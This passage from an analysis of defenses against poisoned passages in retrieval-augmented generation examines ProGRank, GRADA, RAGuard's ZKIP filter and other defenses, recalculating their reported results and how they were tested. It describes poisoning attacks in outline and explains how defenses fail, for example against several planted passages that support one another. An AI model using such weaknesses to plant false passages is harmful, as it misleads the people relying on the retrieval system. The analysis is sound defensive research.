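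Rep = ‖(**g**₁ + … + **g**_R)/R‖ / √((‖**g**₁‖² + … + ‖**g**_R‖²)/R)

Rep is 1 if all the gradients are identical and close to 0 if they cancel out. Suppose a passage matches because of one token, and dropping that token reduces the gradient to zero in half the runs. Rep is then 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71. The penalty is −ln(Rep), here 0.35, and a further penalty P_dr grows with the distance of single runs from the average. The new score is

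s̃ = s − w (P_rep + P_dr), with w = 1/(1 + e^−(s − μ))

where *s* is the cosine similarity and μ is a high score within the query's candidate list. Yin and colleagues intend *w* to be near 1 for high-scoring passages and near 0 for the rest, so that the penalty acts only where it matters. The printed formula does not do this. Cosine similarities in one list seldom differ by more than a few tenths, and *w* is 0.57 for a passage 0.3 above μ and 0.43 for one 0.3 below. Unless the code scales the difference, every candidate gets roughly half its penalty. Half of 0.35 is 0.17, easily enough to push a relevant passage with an uneven match out of the top five.

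The tests used 100 queries from each of MS MARCO, NQ and HotpotQA, with 50 clean passages per query plus the planted ones. Yin and colleagues give the poison hit and recall rates only in charts, but state that the top-50 hit rate fell to around 30% on NQ and MS MARCO. Because each query has only 50 clean passages, it avoids a hit only if all of them rank above every planted passage. This must have happened for about 70% of queries on those two datasets. By that measure, ProGRank separates poison from clean text very well.

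Yin and colleagues report only the quality of the language model's answers on clean data, not nDCG or recall. With ProGRank, a word-overlap score (F1) on HotpotQA fell from 0.440 to 0.304, a loss of 31%. On MS MARCO, a similar score (ROUGE-L) fell from 0.235 to 0.202. On NQ, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.175 to 0.225, but this may be a difference of only two answers. The averages and standard deviations fit two runs of 20 questions each, in which case ProGRank answered 9 of 40 correctly and the undefended system answered 7.

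ProGRank was also tested against attacks designed to evade it. End-to-end attack success, as judged by a language model, rose slightly, from 0% to 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.4% on NQ and 1.9% on MS MARCO. The table doesn't include results for the undefended system, so readers cannot check whether the new attacks were still strong without the defense. Poisoned passages that spread their match over many words to look stable may rank lower even when there is no defense.

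Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, compare the retrieved passages with one another. Clean passages on a subject tend to be alike, while a poisoned passage resembles the query more than it resembles them. GRADA links passages *i* and *j* with the weight

w_ij = max(sim(i, j) − α (sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)), 0)

Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between clean passages and 0.35 between poisoned and clean ones. As an invented example, suppose a clean passage has a query similarity of 0.6, a poisoned one has 0.9, and α = 0.4. The link between two clean passages is then 0.82 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.34. Between the poisoned passage and a clean one, 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9) is negative, so the link is 0. GRADA passes scores along the links, as Google's PageRank does for web pages, so isolated passages rank low. The system retrieves ten passages and keeps the five ranked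 highest.

The attacker planted one passage per question instead of PoisonedRAG's usual five, because five filled the whole list and left nothing to measure. The tests used Contriever as the retriever, 100 questions per dataset, and three random seeds. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 and PoisonedRAG's HotFlip version.

| Dataset | Clean exact match, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---:|---:|
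| NQ | 58.6% → 62.0% | 55.0% → 4.0% |
| MS MARCO | 76.0% → 75.3% | 42.5% → 6.3% |
| HotpotQA | 64.3% → 50.0% | 62.0% → 7.3% |

HotpotQA questions need facts from two documents, often on different subjects. These documents may have little in common, in which case GRADA treats a useful one as an outlier. The gain on NQ probably comes in part from choosing the best five of ten documents, which any reranker can do. BGE-reranker, an ordinary reranker with no defense against poisoning, reached 64.7% on NQ and 68.0% on HotpotQA. An owner who already uses it would lose 2.7 points on NQ and 18 on HotpotQA by switching to GRADA.

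GRADA also needs most passages to be clean, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Planted passages that resemble each other can support each other just as clean ones do.

### Training the retriever on false passages

In RAGuard, Kumar and colleagues take a small retriever, MiniLM, and fine-tune it on false versions of relevant passages. For a query *q*, a true passage d⁺ and a false one d⁻, the training loss is

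L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

The loss reaches zero once the true passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the false one. A language model wrote the false passages by inventing facts, contradicting the original or corrupting its reasoning. The evaluation compares this retriever with one trained the same way on clean passages only.

At 10% poisoning on NQ, adversarial training raised Recall@5 from 0.259 to 0.319 and lowered the attack success rate from 0.101 to 0.072. An attack counts as successful if a poisoned passage outranks the correct one and misleads the language model. Kumar and colleagues calculate this rate only over queries whose retrieved candidates included a poisoned passage. They also report the number of these queries, so readers can convert the published rates back into counts.

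| Poisoning | Recall@5, clean training | Recall@5, adversarial training | Queries counted | Successful attacks, clean training | Successful attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.282 | 0.301 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 0.268 | 0.323 | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.259 | 0.319 | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.256 | 0.327 | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.256 | 0.318 | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The improvement at 10% poisoning is a difference of two queries. The adversarially trained retriever did worse at the other three poisoning levels, and over all four it allowed 30 successful attacks, compared with 23 for the baseline. Differences this small are consistent with no effect, but they don't support the claim that adversarial training reduced attack success. The counting method also leaves out any benefit from keeping poisoned text out of the candidates altogether, which is the main thing such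 training should achieve.

The reported figures in the first row show no loss of retrieval quality from adversarial training when there is no poison. Recall@5 rose by 0.019, and MRR was practically unchanged (0.201 against 0.200). About a third of the 0.060 gain in Recall@5 at 10% poisoning is therefore present without any poisoning.

The two gains may not carry over to new queries. The NQ data consist of 1,000 records, and the recall scores cover 1,000 queries, so the test apparently includes the questions used in training. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorized which passages belong to those questions. On the medical collection NFCorpus, adversarial training did not improve clean Recall@5 (0.018, against 0.019 without it), though scores this low are weak evidence of whether it helps or hurts.

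RAGuard's other layer, called ZKIP, filters the results after retrieval. The language model answers once with all five passages and once more without each of them, six answers in all. Each passage gets the score

A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 max(0, ΔH_i)

where s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without passage *i*, and ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. ZKIP removes the passage with the highest score. Successful attacks on the clean-trained retriever fell from 7 to 0 at 10% poisoning and from 10 to 0 at 30%. This is much stronger evidence than the results for adversarial training, although zero out of 69 still allows a true rate of up to 5.3%.

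Recall@5 for the clean-trained retriever is identical to three decimals with and without ZKIP in both runs. Relevant passages often change the answer, as poisoned ones do, so a filter that removes passages for changing the answer should sometimes remove a relevant one. Either ZKIP never did, or the evaluation calculated recall before filtering.

ZKIP is also weak against several planted passages that support the same answer. Removing one leaves the others, so the answer stays the same and no passage stands out. Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness of the single-pass filter and leave measuring it to future work.

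### The test conditions side by side

The table summarizes the conditions behind these figures.

| | RAGPart, RAGMask | ProGRank | RAGuard | GRADA | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | NQ, FiQA | NQ, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | NQ, NFCorpus | NQ, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | NQ, MS MARCO, HotpotQA |
| Queries | Test number not given | 100 per dataset: 20 for retrieval, 80 for answers | 1,000 on NQ; 33–190 for attack success | 100 per dataset, three seeds | 200 per dataset |
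| Retriever | Contriever, ANCE, Multilingual E5, GTE Large | Contriever, DPR, BGE | MiniLM, fine-tuned | Contriever | DPR, Contriever-ms |
| Clean metric | Success rate | Answer quality | Recall@5, MRR | Exact match of answers | nDCG@10, answer accuracy |
| Poison metric | Poison retrieved (ASR@k) | Hit and recall rates; end-to-end success | Poison outranks the correct passage and misleads the model | End-to-end success; poison left in the top five | Filtering rate; end-to-end success |
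| *k* | Not given | 5–50; 5 for answers | 5 | 5, chosen from 10 | 10 |
| Budget | Three altered documents per query | Five per query for PoisonedRAG | 5–30% of records | One per query | Five per query, or five in total for trigger attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, or none for query copying | Weights | No weights | Weights for two attacks, none for two | Can run the retriever but not retrain it |
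| Poison rebuilt for the defense | No | Yes, in a separate test | No | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Missing from the main results | *k*; retrieval quality under attack | Clean nDCG or recall; exact poison rates | ZKIP on a clean corpus | Clean retrieval score | ASR@k |

NQ is the only dataset in every column, and no two columns have the same metric for clean retrieval. Only Kim and colleagues report nDCG@10. Kim and colleagues' main results and the results on RAGuard's retriever come closest to including all four runs (clean and poisoned corpus, each with the defense off and on).

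### Comparing two published results

To show that one defense has a better trade-off than another, researchers need to test both with the same clean metric, the same poison metric at the same *k*, the same attack and budget, and the same starting retriever, and to choose operating points fairly. Two of the results above look more comparable than most because both use NQ, Contriever and HotFlip.

- With RAGMask, clean success falls from 78% to 69%, and attack success falls from 87% to 7%.
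- With GRADA, clean exact match rises from 58.6% to 62.0%, and attack success falls from 55% to 4%.

These figures fail most of the conditions for comparison. At face value, GRADA does better on both measures, with a gain instead of a loss and less remaining poison.

| Condition | RAGMask | GRADA | Can the figures be converted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean metric | Relevant document retrieved | Correct answer | Only roughly |
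| Poison metric | Poison retrieved | False answer given | Partly |
| *k* | Not given | 5 | No |
| Attack and budget | Tokens added to three irrelevant documents | One passage written to give a false answer | No |
| Retriever | Contriever | Contriever | Apparently the same |
| Operating point | One threshold | One value of α | Not without matching curves |

A rough conversion between the clean metrics shows that a drop in retrieval success can produce a much smaller drop in exact match. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 answered 23.7% of GRADA's NQ questions correctly. If the retriever finds a relevant passage for 78% of the questions, as in RAGMask's test, the model must answer about 68% of those questions correctly to reach 58.6% overall. A nine-point drop in retrieval success, as with RAGMask, would then lower exact match by 0.09 × (68 − 24), or only about four points. With 100 questions, the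 margin of error around 58.6% is nearly ten points, so GRADA's test could easily miss a loss as large as RAGMask's.

The poison metrics can be made more comparable because GRADA's attacker plants only one passage per question, so the share of planted passages that stay in the top five equals ASR@5. Zheng and colleagues report that GRADA pushed over 70% of them out of the top five on NQ, which leaves an ASR@5 of up to 30%. Their text and chart caption attribute this result to different versions of GRADA. RAGMask's ASR@5 is 7%, which reverses the order of the two defenses. GRADA's end-to-end rate can still be 4%, because a single false passage often doesn't change the model's answer when four clean ones accompany it.

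Calculation cannot recover the missing *k* or predict how GRADA would perform on RAGMask's altered documents. The two results support the claim that each defense greatly reduced the attack it was tested against, but not a claim about which defense is better.

### Rerunning rival defenses in one test

Researchers proposing a new defense can avoid most of these problems by running older defenses themselves under shared conditions. Yin and colleagues did this for GRADA, GMTP and RAGuard, using the same candidate passages, attacks, language models and scoring. In the table, "clean" is the answer-quality score on clean data, and "attack" is end-to-end attack success, judged by a language model and averaged over three attacks.

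| Defense | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, attack | NQ, clean | NQ, attack | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, attack | Seconds per query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.440 | 91.2% | 0.175 | 75.6% | 0.235 | 89.1% | – |
| GRADA | 0.251 | 8.1% | 0.150 | 5.5% | 0.251 | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 0.300 | 2.1% | 0.100 | 9.3% | 0.245 | 6.9% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 0.431 | 37.7% | 0.175 | 30.7% | 0.235 | 38.5% | 118.2 |
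| ProGRank | 0.304 | 0.0% | 0.225 | 0.0% | 0.202 | 0.0% | 4.7 |

Comparisons within this table are much more informative than comparisons between papers. On HotpotQA, ProGRank has a lower attack rate and a higher clean score than GRADA. On MS MARCO, ProGRank still has the lower attack rate, but GRADA has the higher clean score, so neither is better on both measures. GRADA also takes a fifth as long as ProGRank.

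The rerun also tests claims from the original papers. RAGuard's filter stopped every attack in Kumar and colleagues' own evaluation but let through 31% to 39% in the rerun. Yin and colleagues used an earlier version of RAGuard, which may account for some of the difference. A more likely reason is that PoisonedRAG plants five passages per query and the filter removes only one, a weakness Kumar and colleagues describe. GRADA's loss on multi-step questions, by contrast, appears in both papers. Its clean score on HotpotQA fell by 22% in its own test and by 43% in the rerun. Because the two teams used different language models and metrics, this is one of the better-supported findings about these defenses.

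Reruns are still limited because the team that proposes a new defense also designs the test. Yin and colleagues chose ProGRank's number of runs, probed layer and type of disturbance by comparing several options on a fifth of the queries. They measured answers under attack on the remaining queries, so they tuned ProGRank on the same datasets and attacks as the test but not on the same questions. They describe no similar search for the other three defenses. They also do not list the retriever among the shared conditions. They averaged ProGRank's results over three retrievers and may have run the other defenses with a different selection.

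The columns may also differ in sample size. ProGRank's accuracy under attack includes the entries 0.300 ± 0.483, 0.400 ± 0.516 and 0.200 ± 0.422, which are exactly the means and standard deviations of 3, 4 and 2 correct answers out of ten. The entries for the other defenses are consistent with samples of 23 to 100 questions. However, some ProGRank entries do not fit the ten-question pattern, and the paper describes a test on 80 queries. The sample size affects how much can be concluded from ProGRank's attack success rates of zero. If no attack succeeds in 80 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%. With ten questions it could be as high as 28%, and the results would no longer separate ProGRank from GRADA or GMTP.

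Even a careful rerun can misjudge competing defenses if it tests each at only one setting. GRADA's α, GMTP's threshold and RAGMask's δ each trade clean retrieval quality for protection, and a defense's default setting may suit a different attack. Zheng and colleagues chose α = 0.4 for GRADA after tests on NQ with one planted passage per question, whereas PoisonedRAG in the rerun plants five. A fairer rerun would give every defense the same number of tuning attempts on separate data, then compare their poison rates at the same loss of clean quality.
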